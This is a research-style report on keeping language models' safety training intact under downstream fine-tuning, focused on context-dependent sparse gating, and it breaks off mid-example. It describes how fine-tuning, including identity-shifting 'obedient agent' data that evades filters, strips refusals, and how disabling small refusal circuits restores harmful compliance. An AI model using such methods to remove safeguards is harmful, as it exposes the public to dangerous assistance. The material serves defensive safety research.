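# Context-dependent sparse gating as a way to keep safety training intact when language models are fine-tuned

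## Safety training and what later fine-tuning does to it

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests and to behave acceptably in other ways. Other people then often fine-tune the released model, training it further on their own data so that it writes in a house style, for example, or answers medical exam questions. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. This loss looks like an old problem in neural networks, which tend to lose an earlier skill while they learn a later one. One remedy for that problem is context-dependent gating, in which the network switches on a different, sparse set of its units for each task. We don't yet know whether something similar could protect safety training. Nearly all the relevant experiments measure refusal, and most use open models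 of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### From raw text to a customised model

The network consists of layers, each of which transforms its input using adjustable numbers called weights. A mid-sized open model has about eight billion of them. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, so a change in an early layer alters the input to all the later ones. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and computes a gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

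Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a bomb recipe. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Safety training is part of this stage. A typical example pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with a short apology and a refusal.

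A customer or downstream developer who fine-tunes the model starts from the weights that safety training left. In the usual, supervised form, the trainer supplies requests $x$ with desired answers $y$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The formula has no term for refusal. If the data include no harmful requests, whatever happens to refusal is a by-product of learning something else.

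Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model runs with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Keeping the original weights does not by itself protect the safety training, because the model's behaviour depends on the sum.

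### Refusal weakens even on harmless data

The standard reference for the problem is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public API, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights were publicly available. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score, before and after fine-tuning.

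| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, none openly harmful (worst result over several training lengths) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

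The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The last two rows are surprising because Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of questions and tasks with helpful answers, and Qi and colleagues trained on each for only one pass. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2; higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Fine-tuning eroded refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more easily than others, perhaps because the original safety data covered those categories less well.

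Both models are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instruction datasets, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca weakened refusal in every LoRA run on the seven main models, while school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) and medical exam questions mostly did not. Two runs with the same model and data but different random seeds could end as much as 26 points apart. *Benign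 Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in models that take spoken input.

### Who trains, and on what

A method that protects safety training from one kind of fine-tuning may be useless against another, so the data and the trainer's goal both matter.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines benign fine-tuning as fine-tuning on data that contain no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who turns a safe model into a study aid for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never checks whether it survived. Nothing this developer wants conflicts with refusal, so a perfect method could teach the model the new task and leave its refusal behaviour intact.

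Accidental contamination is harder to defend against. A company that trains on its own customer logs may include a few harmful requests with compliant answers because nobody read every line. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unforgotten Safety* that such data pose a problem beyond forgetting, since the new examples directly conflict with the model's earlier safety training. A defence has to stop the model from learning the harmful examples while it learns the rest of the dataset.

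Some people fine-tune a model specifically to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of them and cost less than 20 cents. Researchers often group this case with accidental contamination as "harmful fine-tuning" and simulate both by mixing a fixed share of harmful examples into ordinary data. *Antibody* (2026), for instance, assumes a user who adds them "intentionally or unintentionally". This simulation leaves out a deliberate attacker's ability to study the defence and adapt to it. The "obedient agent" examples, for example, trained the model to accept a new identity that always follows orders, and none of the content filters that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. An attacker could even search entirely benign data for the examples that most damage safety training.

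The other division is about who controls the fine-tuning. In provider-run fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples (at least ten, according to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*), and the provider trains and hosts the model. Microsoft does not let customers of its comparable service download the fine-tuned model. The provider therefore has several chances to intervene. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists filtering the data, testing the finished model and moderating its use. Microsoft describes a screen that fails jobs containing harmful data and a safety test before deployment. Screening can miss harmful data, however. In 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues gave it. More important for this report, the provider also controls the training procedure. It can forbid changes to chosen weights, penalise them, or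 mix refusals into the customer's data, even if the customer would not have done so.

Anyone who holds the weights can bypass these protections by deleting a gate in the software around the model or training away one in the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) rightly calls the release of weights irreversible. A safer training recipe still helps the many users of open models who would rather keep refusal intact, but it doesn't stop an attacker who chooses not to use it. Stanford HAI (2024) warned that customer fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

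The market is shifting between these arrangements. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, is still growing. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), users bring their own training code as well as their own data, so the provider can control less of the procedure than OpenAI could.

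### Scoring safety

The commonest measure is the attack success rate. A researcher puts a set $H$ of harmful requests to the model, a judge (usually another language model) labels each answer, and the score is the share of unsafe ones:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } H \text{ with an unsafe answer}}{|H|}.$$

Some studies report a measure of harmful output, where lower is safer. Others report the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model that declines everything scores well on either measure, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. The XSTest benchmark tests for this with 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones.

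A model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer, so not every non-refusal is a successful attack. Cao and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text, and counted only compliance as harmful. A cruder test that looks for stock apologies would count deflections and incoherent text as successful attacks.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that a loss of capability can look like a loss of safety. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on five harmless datasets, tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts, and compared two automatic judges. One was Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, and the other labels answers as compliance or refusal. After Qwen-3-8B was trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice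 science questions, the share of its answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful rose from 7% to 36%. But ARC teaches a model to reply with a single letter, and the Qwen models had begun to answer safety questions that way too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. A single letter gives no help to someone planning a crime, so much of the apparent loss of safety was probably a loss of the ability to hold a conversation.

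The judges also disagreed on coherent answers. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, compliance scores were generally higher than harmfulness scores because some answers complied harmlessly, and the smallest model's two scores often moved in opposite directions during training. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes reduced the rate of harmful answers. Qwen-3-4B gave harmful answers to 27% of the prompts before training on GSM8K and to 8% afterwards. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that researchers should first choose training settings that make the model good at the customer's task, then measure safety and report the coherence of the answers alongside it.

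Several groups have tested the safety of Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning it on GSM8K, with different results. Cao and colleagues found its refusals essentially intact. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports "substantial safety degradation". Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the fine-tuned model safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. The studies used different training recipes and tests, so these results need not contradict each other, but they are a reason to trust comparisons within one study much more than comparisons of percentages across studies.

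Refusal is only one part of safety. A model could refuse every request for help building a weapon and still invent medical facts or flatter a user into a bad decision. Most experiments don't measure whether a method that preserves refusal also preserves other safe behavior. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers that track truthfulness as well as attack success.

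### Forgetting as a diagnosis

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose an earlier skill rapidly and drastically while learning a new one. It happens because training on the second task changes weights that the first task depended on. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, experiments in 1989 and 1990 revealed more severe damage than researchers had first expected in the 1980s, when they guessed that many small changes might cancel out. The same network can usually learn both tasks if examples of the two alternate during training, so the forgetting comes from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

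Alssum and colleagues treat safety training followed by customer fine-tuning as a two-task problem. The first task is safety, and the second is the customer's data. The aim is to learn the second task while keeping the error on the first about where safety training left it. This framing makes every technique from continual learning, the field that studies how networks can learn tasks one after another, a candidate for preserving safety training.

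Forgetting may explain only part of the loss of safety training, or none of it. Qi and colleagues offered it as one possible cause, and the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as another, since data that reward helpfulness may make the model more compliant in general. When they added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scored answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better. They attributed the shortfall to the method, since imitating sample refusals is a weaker form of training than the human feedback behind the original model. Cao and colleagues found that a simple classifier fitted to the original model's residual stream could still separate harmful from harmless requests in all 138 fine-tuned models, including those that complied with most of the harmful ones. If those models forgot something, it was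 probably how to turn that internal signal into a refusal.

Continual learning offers several ways to protect an earlier skill. Replay mixes stored examples of the skill into later training, as with the added refusals. Stabilisation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the skill. Context-dependent processing, which includes gating, reserves parts of the network for particular tasks, so training on a new task is less likely to disturb the parts an old task uses.

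## Context-dependent gating on a hundred image tasks

Context-dependent gating (XdG) came out of a neurobiology department. Animals learn many tasks without losing the early ones, and Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, combined two mechanisms that may help brains do this. The first makes the connections that matter for a skill hard to change. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its dendritic spines (the small bumps on a neuron's branches where most excitatory connections sit) grow and stay larger for months, and erasing them erases the skill. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) had already turned that observation into an algorithm in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The second mechanism puts different skills on different branches. *Leveraging dendritic properties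 to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* describes a 2015 experiment by Cichon and Gan, in which different motor tasks strengthened connections on branches that did not overlap. XdG imitates this crudely by switching whole units on and off instead of branches.

Masse and colleagues tested context-dependent gating on permuted MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels. For each task, they applied one random permutation to the pixels of every image and trained the network to identify the digits. A fully connected network does not use information about which pixels are neighbours, so each permutation is as hard for it as the original. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 2,000 units and ten outputs, one per digit. It trained on 100 permutations in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each, and never went back to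 an earlier one.

The score is the mean accuracy over all the permutations seen so far, and guessing gives 10%. An unprotected network reached 98.5% on a single permutation. Its mean fell to 52.5% after ten permutations and to 19.1% after a hundred.

### Stiffer springs for the important weights

The obvious remedy in 2018 was stabilisation. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) both add a penalty to the error $L_k$ on the current task $k$:

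$$L = L_k + c\sum_i \Omega_i\,\bigl(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{prev}}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{prev}}$ is its value at the end of the previous task, $\Omega_i$ is its estimated importance to all earlier tasks, and $c$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that pull each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. The method depends on these differences in stiffness. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues made every spring equally stiff, the network forgot less of the first task but could not learn the second one properly.

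EWC measures importance with the Fisher information, which it computes after training on a task has finished:

$$\Omega_i^{k} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $x$ is an input from the finished task and $y$ is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. A weight gets a high value if nudging it would change the predicted probabilities a lot.

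SI, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, keeps its accounts during training. At every step $t$ it multiplies the change in a weight by the negative gradient of the error, which gives roughly the amount by which that change lowered the error. It then adds up these contributions over the whole task and divides by the square of the weight's total movement $\Delta\theta_i$:

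$$\omega_i^k=\sum_t \bigl(\theta_i(t)-\theta_i(t-1)\bigr)\left(-\frac{\partial L_k(t)}{\partial \theta_i}\right),\qquad \Omega_i^k=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\omega_i^k}{(\Delta\theta_i)^2+\zeta}\right).$$

The small constant $\zeta$ prevents division by zero. As Zenke and Laborieux (2024) explain in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, SI uses the whole training path, while EWC uses only the end point. Both methods require known task boundaries because they update the springs when one task ends and the next begins.

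Stabilisation worked well for ten permutations, with a mean accuracy of 95.3% for EWC and 97.0% for SI, but after a hundred these fell to 70.8% and 82.3%. Part of this decline came from difficulty learning new permutations rather than from forgetting old ones. The importance values add up from task to task, so the penalty for changing the weights keeps growing. Masse and colleagues found that the weights moved less and less as the sequence went on, and that accuracy on each new permutation dropped accordingly.

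### Switching off four units in five

XdG selects a new random 80% of the hidden units for each task and sets their activity to zero. The same units stay off whenever the network is trained or tested on that task.

Switching a unit off also protects the weights attached to it, for a reason that follows from the gradient of a single weight. Let $w_{ji}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and let $m_j$ be unit $j$'s entry in the mask, 1 for on and 0 for off. The unit adds up its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$:

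$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}h_i,\qquad h_j=m_j\,\phi(z_j).$$

The gradient of the error with respect to the weight is then the activity coming in times the error signal $\delta_j$ at the receiving unit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}}=h_i\,\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=m_j\,\phi'(z_j)\sum_l w_{lj}\,\delta_l .$$

If the sending unit is off, $h_i$ is zero, and if the receiving unit is off, $m_j$ is zero and so is $\delta_j$. The product is zero in either case, so training can change only the weights between two active units.

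Adam, the training algorithm in these experiments, carries momentum over from earlier steps, so it can keep changing a weight for a while after the weight's gradient reaches zero. Masse and colleagues reset this stored momentum between tasks so that momentum from one task doesn't change weights during the next.

Gating alone gave a mean accuracy of 97.1% after ten permutations, slightly better than either stabiliser. After a hundred, its accuracy was 61.4%, worse than both, but gating combined with either stabiliser reached 95.4%. The table also shows results for two intermediate designs and for a second set of tasks made from photographs.

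| Method | Permuted MNIST, 100 tasks | ImageNet, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| EWC | 70.8% | 11.6% |
| SI | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| Task signal with EWC | 87.3% | 44.4% |
| Task signal with SI | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| Split network and task signal with EWC | 91.4% | 42.5% |
| Split network and task signal with SI | 93.1% | 40.0% |
| Gating with EWC | 95.4% | 52.4% |
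| Gating with SI | 95.4% | 50.7% |

The "task signal" networks have no gates but receive an extra input, through trainable weights, that identifies the current task. This is the fairest baseline for gating, since a task-specific mask also gives the network that information and plain EWC or SI does not. On permuted MNIST, adding gating to EWC raised accuracy by 24.6 points, while adding only the task signal raised it by 16.5. With SI, the gains were 13.1 and 7.3 points. So more than half of XdG's advantage over plain stabilisation could come from giving the network the task's identity.

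The split network tests whether a cruder partition would be enough. It has five separate subnetworks with 733 units in each hidden layer, which gives it the same number of weights as the full network. Each subnetwork handles 20 of the 100 tasks, and those 20 tasks still interfere with one another. Random masks avoid this by giving each task its own combination of units, though each combination overlaps slightly with all the others.

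### Why gating alone runs out

These estimates of the overlap follow from the paper's settings but do not appear in the paper. With 80% of the units off, each task uses 400 of the 2,000 units in a hidden layer. Any two tasks share about a fifth of those, or 80 units. A weight between the two hidden layers can change only when the units at both ends are on, which happens in about $0.2\times0.2=4\%$ of tasks. Each task therefore trains about 160,000 of the 4 million weights between these layers.

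Now take a weight that the first task used. Each later task has a 4% chance of using it too, so the chance that it escapes all of them is

$$0.96^{9}\approx 69\%\ \text{after ten tasks},\qquad 0.96^{99}\approx 2\%\ \text{after a hundred}.$$

After a hundred tasks, about four later tasks have also trained a typical weight from the first task. The random masks have delayed this overlap but not prevented it. Keeping the tasks fully separate would require giving each one its own 400 units, and a layer of 2,000 units has room for only five such sets.

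The calculation counts the weights that later tasks could change, not how much skill is lost. Weights from the input pixels to the first hidden layer are gated at only one end, so each later task uses a fifth of them. Only 13% of the first task's input weights are left unused by nine later tasks, yet accuracy after ten permutations was still 97.1%. Evidently, many of a network's weights can be overwritten before its answers change.

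Stabilisation deals with the overlap that gating leaves between tasks, and gating reduces stabilisation's main weakness, which is that weights become harder to change as tasks accumulate. Masse and colleagues measured this effect between the two hidden layers. After 100 tasks, the average importance of a weight was 0.026 with gating and 0.076 with SI alone, so the gated network had many more weights that it could still change freely. It also made its larger changes in less important weights. While learning the hundredth permutation, it moved its weights almost seven times as far as the ungated network did (a distance of 8.54 against 1.26). When each weight's movement was multiplied by its importance, the gated network moved only about a sixth as much as the ungated one.

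Over a longer sequence of 500 permutations, gating with SI still averaged 90.7% accuracy, while SI alone fell to 54.9%. For the 100-task sequence, the best share of units to switch off was between 80% and 87%. Switching off more leaves each task with less capacity, and switching off fewer increases the overlap between tasks. The best share depends on the size of the network and the number of tasks, so the 80% figure should not be reused for a different network without a new search.

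Masse and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its average result over the whole sequence. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, object to this common practice because it relies on later tasks, which would not yet be available if the tasks really arrived one at a time. They also tested gating on ten permutations, using a network with hidden layers of 1,000 units. Gating alone reached 91.4%, EWC alone reached 94.7%, and the two together reached 96.9%. Which single method does better at ten tasks therefore depends on the details of the network, but combining them helped in both studies.

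### Photographs and contradictory rules

Permuted MNIST is an unusually favourable test because the tasks are equally hard, the pixels of one permutation are unrelated to those of another, and output 7 always means the digit 7. Masse and colleagues therefore divided ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, into 100 tasks of ten categories each. All the tasks shared the same ten outputs, so one output might stand for a kind of fish in the first task and a kind of vehicle in the fiftieth.

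As the table shows, stabilisation alone did barely better than guessing, with 12.3% for SI and 11.6% for EWC. Protecting weights cannot help much when the same output has a hundred different meanings and the network has no information about which one applies. Gating combined with EWC reached 52.4%. Networks that started afresh on every task, and so had nothing to remember, averaged 56.5%.

Two details limit what this result proves. First, the lower, convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, had already been trained on a different set of images. Masse and colleagues froze them before the first ImageNet task and applied gating only to the two fully connected layers above. The experiment therefore shows that gates can protect the last layers of a network when the shared layers below cannot change, but leaves open whether gates could protect those lower layers too. Second, a simpler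 network with no gates in its hidden layers did slightly better, reaching 54.9% with EWC and a separate set of ten outputs for each task. Masse and colleagues regard such a network as impractical because its designer must know the total number of categories in advance.

They also trained a recurrent network, which processes its input over time, on 20 tasks from neuroscience laboratories. In the "Go" task, the network sees a moving pattern and must respond in the direction of the movement, while in "Anti-Go" it must respond in the opposite direction. SI with a task signal averaged 80.0% and scored 43.1% on its worst task. SI with gating averaged 98.2% and scored 92.9% on its worst task. With reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards instead of correct answers, gating averaged 96.4%.

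The Go and Anti-Go tasks are relevant when customer data contradict a model's safety training. The two tasks require opposite responses to the same input, and gating let one network keep both rules, but only because the mask determined which rule applied. After learning a new rule, such a network would still have the old one but would follow it only in the old context. This is a real limitation for refusal, because a model that declines harmful requests under one mask but answers them under another is still unsafe, even though it has forgotten nothing.

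### Who supplies the task label

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the task's identity during both training and testing. Masse and colleagues say that their method cannot identify the current task. How much this matters depends on the problem, and van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three scenarios by the information the network has at test time.

They illustrate the three settings with split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks (0 or 1, then 2 or 3, and so on). In *task-incremental* learning, the network is given the pair an image comes from and only has to choose between its two digits. In *domain-incremental* learning, the network isn't given the pair but doesn't need it, because it only has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. In *class-incremental* learning, it has to identify the digit, which also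 requires working out the pair.

| Scenario | Question at test time | No protection | EWC | SI | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Is this a 0 or a 1? | 87.2% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this digit even or odd? | 59.2% | 64.0% | 65.4% | cannot run |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% | cannot run |

Gating has no entry in the last two rows because it needs a task label to choose a mask. EWC and SI can run without one, but they hardly help. In the class-incremental scenario they score 20%, the same as a network that classifies every image as one of the last two digits it learned. Only methods that replay examples of earlier tasks scored above 90% in that scenario.

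The task-incremental scenario is also the one in which forgetting is easiest to avoid. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that if the task is always known, training a separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely. A method that uses task labels has to improve on that, either by using fewer resources or by letting one task benefit from another. XdG saves resources by fitting a hundred tasks into one network of fixed size. It probably does little for transfer between tasks, as Masse and colleagues concede. Its masks are random, so two closely related tasks share no more units than two unrelated ones.

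Messages typed into a chat model don't come with task labels, so another part of the system would have to supply them. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that this moves the difficulty without removing it. Telling contexts apart is itself a class-incremental problem when the network never sees examples of different contexts together.

### Gates that the network learns or works out

A random mask is the simplest choice, but a network can also learn which units to use. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* shows this in a small example with two tasks. A network trained on both tasks mixed together learned to use different hidden units for each, through the weights that carried the task signal. When the tasks came one after the other, the network forgot the first. The researchers prevented this by setting those weights by hand, so that the task signal excited each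 hidden unit in one task and suppressed it in the other.

Several methods find a mask for each task automatically. Hard attention to the task (HAT) uses gradient descent to learn which units to use for each task. Masse and colleagues ran it on their 100 permutations, where it averaged 93.0% without a separate stabiliser, against 95.8% for gating with SI after the same number of training passes. PackNet works on weights instead of units. After each task, it prunes the network, freezes the remaining weights and leaves the pruned ones for later tasks. Supermasks in superposition keeps a network's random weights fixed and searches for a subnetwork that performs each task.

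PackNet gives a stronger guarantee against forgetting than XdG because its frozen weights cannot change, however many tasks follow, but it eventually runs out of free weights. Supermasks avoid interference because they have no trained weights to overwrite, but it is unclear whether searching through random weights could find a subnetwork for a very complex task.

The harder problem is to do without the label. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, built a network whose gates respond to a context vector $c$, a list of numbers that describes the current situation. Each unit has an ordinary set of weights $w$ and several extra sets $u_1, u_2, \dots$, which they call dendritic segments. Its output is

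$$\hat y=(w^{\top}x+b)\;\sigma\!\left(\max_j u_j^{\top}c\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If one of the segments responds strongly to the context, the unit's ordinary output passes through almost unchanged. If none does, the output shrinks towards zero. The layer then keeps only its most active units and sets the rest to zero. As with XdG, units at zero take no part in learning, so each context trains its own sparse part of the network. Here, though, the parts emerge during training and related contexts can share more of them.

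Iyer and colleagues used the average training image of each task as its context vector. At test time the network receives no task label, so it compares the new image with all the stored averages and uses the nearest one. Mean accuracy over 100 permutations was 81.4%, or 91.6% with SI. The second figure is a little below the 95.4% that Masse and colleagues reached using gating with SI, but their network had the correct task label for every test image. In a stricter version, the network gets no task labels during training either. It uses a statistical test to check whether each new batch of images resembles earlier ones and, if not, starts a new average. This version reached 76.9%.

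Labels are therefore unnecessary at test time if the inputs reveal the context. Permuted digits do, because each permutation puts the ink in different places and even a blurry average is distinctive. Video games do too. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent with EWC on ten Atari games and used a separate module to identify which game was on the screen. Supplying the true label instead improved the agent's scores only modestly. The nearest-average method would be much less reliable if two contexts had similar inputs and differed only in the correct response, as Go and Anti-Go do. The stricter version also needs each batch to come from a single task, and mixed customer data would not meet that requirement.

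A method from October 2026 works out the gates from worked examples. Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, build each layer from several parallel subnetworks and give every unit in each of them an adjustable gain. To set the gains for a task, the method takes a small batch of labelled examples and works backwards from the correct answers to the activity that each layer ought to have had. It then chooses the gains that bring each layer closest to this target, with a penalty that favours zeros. The solution for one gain $\gamma$, with the others held fixed, is a simple formula:

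$$\gamma=\operatorname{sign}(b)\,\frac{\max(|b|-\alpha,\,0)}{a}.$$

Here $b$ measures how well the unit's output matches the part of the target that the other subnetworks leave unexplained, $a$ is the unit's average squared output, and $\alpha$ is a threshold. When $b$ is below $\alpha$, the unit's gain is exactly zero, and the unit takes no part in computation or learning. A second, slower stage of training adjusts the shared weights while the gains stay fixed.

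After a sequence of two-digit tasks, the network averaged 97.8% on the tasks it had seen, against 45.6% for EWC and 30.1% for ordinary training. With its weights frozen, it also reached 95.6% on new pairings of familiar digits, such as 3 against 6 after learning 3 against 4 and 5 against 6. The gates were nearly identical for matching pairs of digits and had almost nothing in common for pairs that shared no digit, so similar tasks could reuse the same parts of the network, which random masks would not allow.

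The comparison with EWC needs a caveat because the gated network sets its gains at test time using labelled examples of the current task (64 in the main experiment), which reveal which two digits the task involves. Njupoun and colleagues describe their setting as class-incremental, but by van de Ven and Tolias's definition it is closer to task-incremental, with labelled examples in place of a task label. Someone still has to provide those examples whenever the context changes. The backward calculation of targets also takes a lot of computation in large networks, and the experiments so far have used only small images.

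## What a gated language model would look like

Suppose a company builds a maths tutor for schools by fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model with eight billion parameters on a few thousand harmless worked solutions. To protect the model's refusals, the company confines this training to a sparse subnetwork reserved for tutoring. Later, a pupil who has been practising quadratic equations asks the tutor how to make a pipe bomb, a request the original model would have declined.

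The company is fictional, but fine-tuning on maths data can damage safety training. Alssum and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems. Its attack success rate was then 66.0%. They tried six continual-learning methods as remedies, but not gating.

The obvious place for gates in a transformer is the feedforward block, the part of each layer that contains its hidden units. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers. Each unit computes an activation $a_i$ from the residual stream $h$, multiplies its own output vector $v_i$ by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. With a mask, the block computes

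$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_i m_i\,a_i(h)\,v_i ,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. Suppose the tutor's mask leaves 20% of the units on, as in the image experiments, and the company freezes everything outside the feedforward blocks. Suppose also that none of the units that refusal depends on are in the tutor's 20%. That is a generous assumption, but it shows what gating could achieve at best.

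### Three operations that share a name

Researchers use "gating" and "masking" loosely for three operations with different effects.

| Operation | Does the unit still affect the answer? | Can fine-tuning change its weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a unit off | No, while it is off | No, while it is off |
| Masking updates | Yes | Only when the mask allows it |
| Freezing | Yes | No, for the whole of fine-tuning |

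XdG switches units off when the network runs, and the protection of their weights follows from that. A mask on updates leaves the running network alone and only filters the training step:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The mask can differ from one batch of data to the next. Freezing a weight amounts to setting its $m_i$ to zero throughout.

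Switching a unit off is also temporary. *DynamicGate-MLP* (Choi, 2025) points out that the unit is still there and that training can change its weights again once a later input turns it on. *Mask2Shield* (2026) switches off selected units while a model practises refusing, so that it learns to refuse without them. Every weight stays trainable, and the paper calls the mask "a training condition, not a parameter-freezing rule". "Gated" can also mean something different in a paper's title. In *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (Retault and Berreby, 2025), the gate is a single trainable number that scales a whole adapter.

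### Only the tutor subnetwork runs

The first design copies XdG exactly. The tutoring mask is on during fine-tuning and whenever a pupil uses the tutor, so the units that produce refusals are off both times. Fine-tuning cannot damage these units, but they also cannot make the tutor refuse the pipe-bomb question.

It is hard to predict what the tutor would do instead. Its training contained only maths, so it might reply with nonsense or an equation. But if the subnetwork has kept enough general knowledge and fluency to explain word problems to a child, it has probably kept some chemistry too.

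*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this with three pretrained models. It searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of feedforward neurons that could produce refusals without the other feedforward neurons. The search changed only the masks that selected neurons, not the weights, and rewarded refusals from the selected neurons and compliance from the rest of the model. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the model's parameters. Switching it off raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 48% to 91% for Llama-3-8B, from 33% to 89% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 42% to 88% for Mistral-7B. Switching off equally many random neurons had a much smaller effect. None of these models had been through safety training, so their refusals were already weak. Still, switching off a tiny part of a model can remove most of its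 refusals and leave it able to answer harmful requests.

If the company compared the tutor's safety weights with the original ones, it would find no difference, and the tutor might also do well on a refusal test with the tutoring mask removed. Neither check would show how the tutor answers the pupil, because preserving the weights behind a behaviour preserves the behaviour only if those weights are in use.

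### Safety units run beside the tutor

The company could instead freeze the safety units and keep them always on, while the tutor subnetwork trains and runs beside them. Both sets of units would then respond to the pipe-bomb question and add their outputs to the same residual stream.

Imagine that the final state of the stream gives two scores, one for starting a refusal and one for starting a compliant answer. In the original model the refusal score is 4 and the compliance score is 1. If these were the only options, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities would give

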